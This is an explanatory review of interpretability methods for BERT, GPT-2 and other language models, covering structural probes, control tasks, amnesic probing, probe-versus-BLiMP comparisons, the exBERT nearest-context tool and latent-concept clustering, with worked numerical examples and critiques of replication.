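The distance between two words in a parse tree is the number of links on the path between them. It can differ a lot from their distance in the sentence. Hewitt's blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away because the chef was out of food. The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because any two words at distance 1 are linked.

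Hewitt and Manning tested whether distances between embeddings match distances in the tree. An embedding also has to hold information unrelated to syntax, so they first apply a linear map, a matrix B that turns each embedding h into a vector of k numbers. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The entries of B are all that the probe learns. Training adjusts them on annotated sentences to minimise

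Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | t(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where t(i, j) is the distance in the tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s.

Suppose each word in "Maria lost her watch" had an embedding with only four entries, the last of which marks words that stand for a person. The embeddings are (1, 0, 0, 2) for "Maria", (0, 0, 0, 0) for "lost", (0, 1, 1, 2) for "her" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "watch". The table compares the distances between words in the tree with the squared distances between their embeddings, before and after applying each of two possible maps.

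| Pair | Links in the tree | Original embeddings | Map that drops the last entry | Less accurate map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, lost | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| lost, watch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| her, watch | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Maria, watch | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| lost, her | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Maria, her | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |

In the original embeddings, "Maria" is closer to "her" than to its verb, because both words stand for a person. Dropping the last entry leaves distances that match the tree exactly. Real probes get only approximate distances, as in the last column, so researchers choose the links by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. An algorithm links the pairs from closest to farthest, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. Here it links "her" and "watch", then "Maria" and "lost", then "lost"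 and "watch", which gives the correct tree. If the probe had placed "lost" and "her" 1.3 apart, the algorithm would have linked them and skipped "lost" and "watch", so only two of the three links would have been right. The percentage of correct links is called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS).

Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and geometry may explain why. Squared distances can match any tree if every link has its own direction at right angles to the others. Ordinary distances can't match a tree in which a word has three or more neighbours, because three points can't all be 1 away from a fourth point and 2 away from each other.

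A second probe recovers the direction of the links. It learns a map that makes the squared length of a word's vector approximate the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. In the example, dropping the last entry of each vector gives squared lengths of 0 for "lost", 1 for "Maria" and "watch", and 2 for "her", which are the correct depths.

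### Scores, baselines and weak spots

Hewitt and Manning applied both probes to BERT and to ELMo, an older model that produces contextual embeddings with a recurrent network instead of attention. They used the Penn Treebank with Stanford Dependencies. The last column below gives the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

| Source of the distances | UUAS | Root found |
|---|---|---|
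| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3% |
| Average of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3% |
| Untrained recurrent network on top of those vectors | 59.8 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4% |

The untrained network is the most informative baseline. It has the same size and design as the ELMo layer, so the 17-point gap between them comes from what ELMo learned in training. Even with the untrained network's vectors, which mix neighbouring words at random, the probe places 59.8% of the links correctly. Giving the probe's map more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although BERT-large's embeddings have 1,024.

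A probe's average score on ordinary text doesn't show where it fails. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and found that the probes were biased towards linking nearby words. When adverbs moved a verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. For words ten links below the root, the probes did little better than distances between the raw embeddings. The predictability of the words had almost no effect on the probes' performance.

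*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) found that probes partly rely on meaning. It took probes trained on normal text and tested them on sentences that were grammatical but nonsensical, like Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Scores fell for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, by an average of 15.4 points for one of the two probes, though in most cases they stayed above the baselines. Part of the score on normal text therefore depends on which words tend to go together. This is compatible with the result above because a surprising word in ordinary text still belongs to a sentence that makes sense.

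### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe trains on tens of thousands of labelled sentences. If each vector identifies its word, a powerful enough probe can memorise a label for every word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second, meaningless task.

For part of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Watch" might always count as a preposition, whether it was a noun or a verb in its sentence. No linguistic rule predicts these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. For finding a word's governing word, they assigned each word one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They define selectivity as

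selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

The following results are for the first contextual layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words by combining their vectors through a single matrix, and the networks have one hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
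| Part of speech | network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Governing word | bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Governing word | network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. When selectivity is low, accuracy alone can't separate the model's contribution from the probe's, though the embeddings may still contain the information. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

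The linear probe and the large network also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large network often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined two clues, the ending "-s" and the evidence that the word is part of a name, into a category that the embedding itself did not represent.

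Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer seems to encode parts of speech best. A linear probe read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may arise only because that layer is closer to the input, which makes the identity of each word easier to read.

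Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that steers the language model with a learned prompt instead of adding a classifier. The paper's other tests had suggested that this probe was the least able to learn the task by itself, yet it reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A control label depends only on the word, and contextual embeddings contain a good deal of information about word identity, so the model supplies part of what the probe needs.

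Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry about powerful probes. The control has to account for the shortcut a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers transplant them. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they beat it by an average of about 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

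### Removing what a probe can read

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's embeddings and measured the effect on word prediction. If a linear probe reads a property along direction w, the following projection removes everything that the vector h contains in that direction:

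h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection trains one, removes its directions too, and repeats these steps until a linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting any part of a vector can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. They then gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step to check whether losing the property could explain the damage.

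The first test used BERT's last layer with the input words visible, so BERT mostly had to reproduce a word it could already see, which it did 94% of the time. Removing coarse part of speech (12 categories such as noun and verb) lowered its accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after random removal. Restoring the labels raised it to 97.3%. In the harder test with masked words, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. The drop was largest for grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for masked determiners but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns, and in some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" and "say" in place of "and" and "of".

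Probes for phrase boundaries identified the first word of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information from BERT's last layer slightly improved its predictions of visible words. The last layer therefore contained information that the final prediction did not need, though BERT may have used it earlier. With masked words, removing phrase-boundary information from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase-boundary result shows that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the information.

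The method was much too crude for dependency relations. It removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions also reduced it to 12.3%, and restoring the labels raised it only to 73.8%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment and compared gentler ways of removing information. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs between the average vector of words with that label and the average vector of all other words. The table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

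| Property | Original study: property / random | Same method, rerun: property / random | Mean projection: property / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 7.1% / 12.3% | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | 12.3% / 56.5% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9% / 89.7% | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% |

In the rerun of the original method, removing random directions harmed word prediction more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those two results were not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the change from the original study to chance factors such as the random seed, which affect how many directions the method removes. For fine-grained part of speech, it removed 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original study. Mean projection needed to remove only 45, and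 removing that many at random had little effect. With this method, removing any of the three properties had a clear effect, though a much smaller one than in the original study. A third method, LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. There is therefore still evidence that BERT's word prediction depends on these properties, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the removal method.

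### Probe accuracy and grammatical skill in 32 models

If probes measure how well a model handles grammar, models with better probe scores should also make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were autoregressive, including models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. Seven process text in both directions, as BERT does, and four were versions of T5, which combines the two designs.

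They trained three kinds of probe on each model, using the Penn Treebank with parses from an automatic parser. The first was the structural probe. The second was a variant that can only rotate the embeddings and stretch them along separate axes. The third predicts each word's governing word, and therefore also the direction of the link. For each kind, they chose the layer that performed best on the treebank, except for the variant, which used the structural probe's best layer.

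To measure the models' grammatical skill, the researchers used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ slightly and only one is acceptable, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers ran the probes on the acceptable sentences and used regression to test whether the probe scores predicted the models' accuracy on the pairs.

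A model whose embeddings are richer overall might do well on both measures even if syntax doesn't link the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that recovers the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. That distance depends on the words' general meanings and hardly at all on their roles in the sentence. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of the differences between models that a probe's score explains, corrected for chance. The correction can push it slightly below zero.

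| Probe | All of BLiMP | Subject–verb agreement | Filler–gap | Reflexives | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.007 | −0.033 | 0.268 | −0.029 |
| Rotation variant | 0.035 | 0.014 | −0.027 | 0.364 | −0.016 |
| Governing word | −0.033 | 0.041 | −0.028 | 0.005 | −0.026 |
| GloVe control | 0.032 | 0.151 | −0.016 | 0.005 | 0.299 |

Filler–gap sentences contain a word such as "what" that belongs to a later position, as in "I know what Maria lost". The column on reflexives covers agreement in sentences such as "Maria saw herself".

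Over the whole benchmark, each grammar probe explained less than 5% of the differences, and no relationship was statistically significant. The probes also failed to predict skill at subject–verb agreement, where knowing the subject should help most. Among the results for individual parts of the benchmark, only the three values above 0.25 were significant. One came from the control probe, which predicted skill with irregular forms although it was designed to ignore syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the other two, both for reflexives, with caution as well.

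In four difficult test sets, the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the link needed to choose the correct sentence in each pair, and whether it did so in exactly the sentences that the model got right. To choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", for example, a model has to connect the verb with "prints" and ignore "vase". In three of the sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time for most models, about as often as two unrelated tests that each succeed half the time. The researchers also compared whole-tree probe scores between the sentences that a model got right and those it got wrong. At least five models had significantly higher scores for the sentences they got right in only 8 of the 67 test sets.

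This is strong evidence against using a probe score to rank models by grammatical skill, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. With only 32 models, the regression could easily miss a moderate relationship, and the models' overall BLiMP scores had little variation to explain. The study covered only English and a few kinds of probe. It also didn't alter the embeddings to see whether the models' predictions changed, so it can't determine whether the models use the trees that the probes recover.

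### What a well-controlled probe can establish

Hewitt's blog post argues that a probe can't show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes syntax in a way that this kind of probe can extract. This narrower claim is still worth testing because it could have turned out false. BERT's training didn't require the distances between its vectors to resemble distances in a syntax tree, and the distances in an untrained network resemble them much less. Diego-Simón and colleagues defend structural probes on similar grounds. Despite the bias towards nearby words, the probes recovered far more links than the raw embeddings or a rule based on word order.

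*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear probes and small networks. It treats accuracy only as a measure of what can be decoded.

A probe can also find information that a model's output does not reveal. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and compared them with the probabilities that the models assign. The probabilities usually separated the sentences better, but on some BLiMP test sets the probes did better in nearly all models. Performance also varies with the type of grammar tested. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), such probes did better on agreement than on ellipsis or quantifiers.

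*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the structural probe's score by grammatical relation for BERT-base, two newer models of the same type, GPT-2 and the larger autoregressive model GPT-J-6B. In BERT-base, the probe recovered passive auxiliaries very well but adverbial clauses (as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them") badly, although the two relations are about equally common in the treebank. In all five models, most of the variation followed from how far apart the linked words usually are and how varied the governing words are. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order, none of these results reappeared. The pattern therefore depends on what a model learns from word order, and the probe could not produce it from just any embeddings,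 even with the same training data.

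## exBERT: matching a word to similar contexts in an annotated corpus

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score depends partly on the probe itself. A vector can also be read without any training, by finding the words in an annotated corpus that have similar vectors and counting their labels. If most of the words closest to "watch" are nouns, its vector probably contains some information about being a noun. Hoover and colleagues built the tool exBERT around this idea, following earlier tools that Strobelt had made for other kinds of network. They first described it in a 2019 preprint and then in a 2020 paper with partly different results. exBERT is a quick way to get ideas about what a layer or head encodes. In the 2020 paper, Hoover and colleagues also claim to replicate earlier findings about BERT's heads, but the heads they name differ from those that Clark and colleagues found.

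### From a word to a histogram

To prepare a corpus, exBERT splits it into sentences and labels each word with spaCy, a program that assigns parts of speech, dependency relations and entity types. If the model splits a word into pieces, each piece gets the word's labels. The model then processes the sentences, and exBERT stores every token's embedding at every layer. For BERT-base, that is 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token. At four bytes each, the numbers for a 50,000-token novel take up about 1.8 gigabytes.

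The user enters a sentence and picks a token and a layer. exBERT finds the 50 stored vectors from that layer with the highest cosine similarity to the token's vector. It lists the matched words in their original sentences, closest first. One histogram counts the labels of the matched words, and a second counts the labels of the words they attend to most. For a direct object such as "watch" in "Maria lost her watch", the first histogram might show mostly nouns and the second mostly verbs.

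The search always returns 50 words, even if nothing in the corpus is very similar. Because BERT's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a high cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a match is good.

### Searching by head

A layer's embedding combines the outputs of all its heads with the vector from the layer before, so it can't be divided up by head. exBERT therefore stores a second vector for each token and layer, which it takes from the point just before the layer mixes its heads:

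C = h̃₁ ⊕ h̃₂ ⊕ … ⊕ h̃ₙ, with h̃ᵢ = hᵢ / |hᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the output of head i for the token, and ⊕ joins the vectors end to end. Dividing by |hᵢ| gives every head's part a length of 1. To search by some of the heads only, exBERT sets the parts of the query that belong to the other heads to zero. The cosine between the query q and a corpus word c is then

cos(q, c) = (1 / √(mn)) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ(q), hᵢ(c))

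where the sum runs over the m selected heads and n is the number of heads in the layer. The factor in front is the same for every corpus word, so the search ranks words by their average cosine over the selected heads.

The following invented outputs, for a layer with two heads, show the effect.

| Word | Output of head 1 | Output of head 2 | Cosine with "escape", head 1 | Cosine with "escape", head 2 | Cosine of the joined vectors |
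|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| escape (query) | (3, 4) | (0, 0.1) | | | |
| flee | (6, 8) | (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| garden | (4, −3) | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A search by head 1 ranks "flee" first, a search by head 2 ranks "garden" first, and a search by both produces a tie. Without the division by length, the search by both would rank "flee" first, with a cosine of almost 1 compared with almost 0 for "garden", because head 2 adds so little to any of these words.

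exBERT scales every head's output to the same length, so that one head with large outputs does not dominate every search. However, this gives full weight to heads that contribute almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators receive large attention weights but contribute short vectors, so a head that attends mostly to the separator will tend to have a short output, which exBERT scales up to match the others.

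### The masked word "escape"

The main example in both versions is a sentence about a girl who "ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", with "escape" masked. The mask token starts with the same word vector whatever word it hides, so BERT has to infer from context that a verb belongs there. The reference corpus is the unmasked text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, so the search compares a vector built from context alone with vectors that also contain information about a visible word.

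In the 2019 preprint, Hoover and colleagues describe the closest matches to the masked token at each layer. At the first layer, the matches are mostly punctuation and determiners, and the token attends most to itself. Some verbs appear at layer 5, and verbs dominate at layer 6. In the following layers, adpositions (the class that includes prepositions) sometimes compete with verbs. At the last layer, the matches are verbs again, and BERT's predictions for the gap include "pass", "mar", "see", "hear" and "breathe".

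The head outputs match verbs at an earlier layer than the embeddings do. A search by all heads already finds mainly verbs at layer 5. One likely reason is that a head's output contains only what the head has just drawn from the sentence, while the embedding also carries over the previous layer's vector. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* found a similar order when it used both kinds of vector from BERT to predict the brain activity of people following stories. Averaged across brain regions in the language network, the best layer for prediction was 7.2 for head outputs and 8.9 for embeddings.

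In the layer-5 search with all heads combined, the masked verb attended most to its direct object, "din", and in 18 of the 50 matches the most-attended word was also a direct object. Hoover and colleagues found that no single head at this layer picked out direct objects. Six heads attended most to "din", but a search by those six mostly returned objects of prepositions. A search by heads 5-6 and 5-9 together did return direct objects, mixed with determiners. They concluded that BERT can detect complex relations like this one in its early to middle layers, but only through a combination of heads.

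This is weak evidence for a combination. Twelve heads can be combined in 4,095 ways, and a researcher who tries several combinations on one sentence may well find one that fits by chance. Testing heads 5-6 and 5-9 on new sentences would show whether they do this reliably. Rogers and colleagues list the conclusion as a hypothesis and note that it rests only on qualitative analysis.

The 2020 paper uses the same sentence and the same corpus, but several results differ.

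| | 2019 preprint | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding at layer 6 | clearly matches verbs | does not match verbs |
| Embedding at layer 9 | past the point where verbs became clear | clearly matches verbs |
| Head outputs | match verbs at layer 5 | match verbs well before the embeddings do |
| Head 5-3 | mainly the root of the sentence | auxiliaries |
| Head for auxiliaries | 5-6 | 5-3 |

Part of the difference may be only in the labels. The preprint explicitly numbers layers and heads from 0. The formula in the 2020 paper numbers heads from 1 to n, and the paper mentions a GPT-2 head 5-12, which could not exist if the 12 heads were numbered 0 to 11. If each version uses its own numbering consistently, the preprint's head 5-3 is 6-4 in the 2020 paper's numbering, so the two descriptions of "5-3" concern different heads. But the preprint's auxiliary head would then be 6-7, which still doesn't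 match the 2020 paper's 5-3.

The same shift would turn the preprint's layer 6 into the seventh layer. The 2020 paper reports no verbs at layer 6 and clear verbs by layer 9, so a change at the seventh layer would fit both accounts. But the preprint numbers its layers inconsistently. A figure labels the text's layer 1 as 0-[all], meaning all heads of layer 0, but labels layer 5 as 5-[all]. The layer at which verbs became clear in 2019 is therefore uncertain by one. Neither version explains the differences, and the 2020 paper doesn't mention that the results changed.

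### Reading the next word in GPT-2

Autoregressive models such as GPT-2 use the vector at each position to predict the next word, so for these models exBERT's histogram counts the labels of the word after each match instead of those of the matched word. For example, a search from "her" in "Maria lost her" might match "his" in "found his hat", and the histogram would count the label of "hat".

Hoover and colleagues use this method to describe several heads in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Head 5-12 attends mainly to an earlier verb, and in the contexts it matches, the next word is usually a direct object. In the example, "her" would attend to "lost", and the next word would be "watch". This differs from BERT's head 8-10, in which the object attends to its verb. GPT-2 computes the vector for "her" without access to later words, so head 5-12 can at most help to predict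 that an object is coming. A head that attends from a determiner to the verb before it would produce much the same histogram, because a determiner after an English verb often introduces the verb's object.

Other heads respond to auxiliaries, which in spaCy's labels include the "to" of "to escape". In the earlier layers, these heads don't reliably distinguish this "to" from the preposition, even when a verb directly follows it. Hoover and colleagues suspect that the heads mainly match the word "to" rather than its function. Some confusion is expected, because GPT-2 has no access to the verb at that position. The auxiliary pattern becomes clear at layer 8, later than the object pattern, which surprised the researchers because they consider auxiliaries the simpler relation. Their comparison rests on example sentences, so it may not hold in general.

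One GPT-2 example shows why they did not want to rely on attention alone. They entered "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients" and looked at GPT-2's prediction after "told". The model gave "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked practically the same for both sentences, while the vectors being mixed had changed far more.

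### Why a histogram needs a base rate

At the first layer, punctuation and determiners were the most frequent matches for the masked word. Hoover and colleagues pointed out that these are the most common tokens in English, so their presence among the matches is weak evidence that BERT encodes the masked word as one of them. All the other histograms, including the ones that look meaningful, need the same correction for how common each category is.

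The next table shows invented counts for one search. "Particle" means a word such as "up" in "gave up".

| Label | Share of the corpus | Expected in 50 random words | Found in 50 matches | Found ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 20% | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Punctuation | 16% | 8 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Verb | 14% | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Determiner | 10% | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Particle | 2% | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Other | 38% | 19 | 10 | 0.5 |

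The vector is much more informative about particles than about nouns, even though nouns have the tallest bar, with 15 of the 50 matches, and only eight matches (16%) are particles. A random sample of 50 words from this corpus would include at least 15 nouns about 6% of the time, but at least eight particles less than once in 100,000 samples.

Even this calculation is too generous, because nearest neighbours are not independent draws. If "gave up" occurs often in the novel, the eight particles may come from near copies of a single phrase. Counting each distinct phrase once would be a simple safeguard.

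The second histogram, for the most-attended words, needs a different comparison. Most of the 50 matches for "escape" at layer 5 were verbs, which often have direct objects, so the 18 direct objects should be compared with how often verbs in the corpus attend most to their objects. The preprint doesn't report this rate. If it is 36%, 50 random verbs would also be expected to give 18 direct objects, but if it is 10%, they would be expected to give only five.

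A base rate also can't separate what a head does in general from what it did with one query. In the preprint, Hoover and colleagues examined head 2-0 by searching from the word "of", which comes before "her" in the example sentence. In all 50 matches, the head attended to the next word. Most of the matched words were prepositions, and the words after them were often possessives. Hoover and colleagues inferred that the head had learned to look for possessives after prepositions. But if a head always attends to the next word, its output depends almost entirely on that word. A search from "of her" will then find other words followed by something like "her", whatever the head does elsewhere. A search from "of the" might well find words followed by determiners instead. The search supports the claim that 2-0 attends to the next word, but the preference for possessives may come from the query.

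### Does exBERT replicate earlier findings?

Hoover and colleagues (2020) write that exBERT can reproduce insights from Clark and colleagues and extend them to other models. Three of their examples concern relations for which Clark and colleagues had also identified a head. The last column gives the accuracy of Clark and colleagues' head, with the simple baseline in brackets. For coreference, the baseline is to choose the nearest earlier expression with the same main word.

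| Relation | Head in exBERT | Evidence in exBERT | Head in Clark and colleagues | Accuracy (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of a preposition | 7-5 | an example sentence, then a search for "in" in part of Wikipedia | 9-6 | 76.3% (34.6%) |
| Coreference | 5-5 | "she" and "her" attend to "Kim" | 5-4 | 65% (52%) |
| Auxiliary | 5-3 | the masked "escape" attends to "to" | 4-10 | 81.1% (71.5%) |

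None of the three pairs of labels match. The papers may count differently, since Clark and colleagues do not state whether they start from 0 or 1. *Explainability in transformer-based models* includes a map of BERT's heads based on their study, with the layers numbered 1 to 12, so their layers probably start at 1, as those in the 2020 exBERT paper appear to. Even if one of the papers counted from 0, shifting both numbers in each label by one would not make any pair match. Shifting only the head number would make only the coreference pair match. The exBERT preprint does shift only the head number when it cites Clark and colleagues' direct-object head, 8-10, as 8-9.

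The two studies may also have used different models. The 2020 exBERT paper uses the cased version of BERT-base, which distinguishes capital letters. It is unclear which version Clark and colleagues used. Their paper mentions the uncased version, which ignores capitals, as an additional check on attention to special tokens. This suggests that the main results came from the cased version, but the example commands in Clark's code repository, *attention analysis*, load the uncased one.

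The two versions are separately trained models, so heads with the same number need not have the same role in both. Head numbers can also mislead within one version, because papers may count from 0 or from 1. *BERTering RAMS* (Gangal and Hovy, 2020) applies Clark and colleagues' scoring to events in uncased BERT-base, checking for example whether a head links "capitulation" to the place where it would happen. The best head found the right word in 17.8% of cases for places and 51.6% for people who communicate something, compared with about 7% for a random word from the same sentence. Head 8,10 is the best for several roles, but the paper counts from 0, so this is not the direct-object head 8-10 if Clark and colleagues count from 1.

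Different head numbers therefore do not prove that exBERT is wrong, but they do mean that it has not confirmed the role of any particular head. It reproduces the general finding that some of BERT's heads connect words in ways that resemble grammatical relations, though the evidence for this varies across the three examples.

The prepositional case is the best supported, because the search for "in" found many other sentences with the same pattern. The annotations did not allow a search for coreference, and the search showed only that head 5-5 tends to connect pronouns with named entities instead of words like "woman" or "mother". The auxiliary example doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. "To" stands directly before "escape", so a head that always attended to the previous word would produce the same attention and similar matches. The verb also attends to its auxiliary in exBERT's example,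 which is the reverse of the direction in Clark and colleagues' result.

Htut and colleagues set a better example of replication, because they scored every head on a treebank and compared the results with fixed offsets. In uncased BERT-large, the best head for auxiliaries scored 81.0%, against 55.5% for the best offset, and the best head for links between prepositions and their nouns scored 88.8%, against 38.7%. These figures support the claim that a second model also has such heads, though Htut and colleagues counted links in either direction. Rogers and colleagues warn that attention visualisations often rely on cherry-picked examples and should not count as definitive evidence.

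Heads chosen by their outputs may also differ from heads chosen by their attention. exBERT finds its matches through outputs, while Clark and colleagues scored attention weights. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, the brain study mentioned above, trained a classifier on the 64 output numbers of each BERT head to predict whether a direct object occurs at a given moment in a story. The best was head 11 of layer 6, which differs from 8-10 under either way of counting. The study also used different text from Clark and colleagues, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using outputs instead of attention.

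In the abstract for a 2019 demonstration of exBERT, Hoover and colleagues wrote that adding up the labels of similar contexts can help explain what each head has learned. They were more cautious in their 2020 paper, acknowledging that exBERT covers only a small number of neighbours for one token at a time, and that these do not necessarily show how a head or embedding behaves in general. They recommend using the tool to narrow down hypotheses, which researchers should then test statistically on a larger scale. According to the documentation they published with the code, corpus search works only for English, and searching by head requires changes to the model's code.

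### Clustering the whole corpus

Searching one word at a time depends on which words a researcher thinks of, and counting labels depends on which labels the corpus already has. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, avoided both limitations by first grouping the vectors and then asking people what the members of each group had in common. They call a group with a recognisable common property a latent concept.

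They took 250,000 sentences from news articles, about 5 million tokens, and processed them with cased BERT-base. Comparing every pair of vectors takes around 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 tokens. They removed words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words such as determiners and prepositions. For words that BERT splits, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.

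The clustering starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward's criterion chooses the pair whose merger adds the least to the total squared distance between vectors and the centres of their clusters. For clusters A and B with centres a and b, the increase is

Δ(A, B) = |A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖a − b‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of vectors. If the centres are a distance of 1 apart, merging two single vectors costs 0.5 and merging two clusters of ten costs 5, so small clusters tend to merge first. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer. They chose this number by trial, to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones, because two standard methods for choosing it gave unreliable results.

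Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences containing the words, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. They also judged whether neighbouring clusters in the merging tree formed a meaningful larger group, and decided that they did in 142 of 187 cases. Agreement between the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, where 1 is perfect. People are good at finding something in common among a group of words, so the 87.1% would be easier to interpret next to a figure for clusters from an untrained BERT.

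Many of the clusters reflect distinctions that exBERT's labels would miss. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages and a neighbouring cluster contained those used for amounts of money, but a part-of-speech histogram would show both as numbers. Other clusters consisted of places in Germany, superlatives ending in "-est", or hyphenated adjectives. One cluster grouped words for female relatives with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate gender. Dalvi and colleagues see this as a bias that BERT learned from its training text.

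The annotators needed 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. The selection had removed most grammatical words and left fairly rare ones, which favours names and specialised terms, so the low syntax count does not imply that the last layer contains little syntax.

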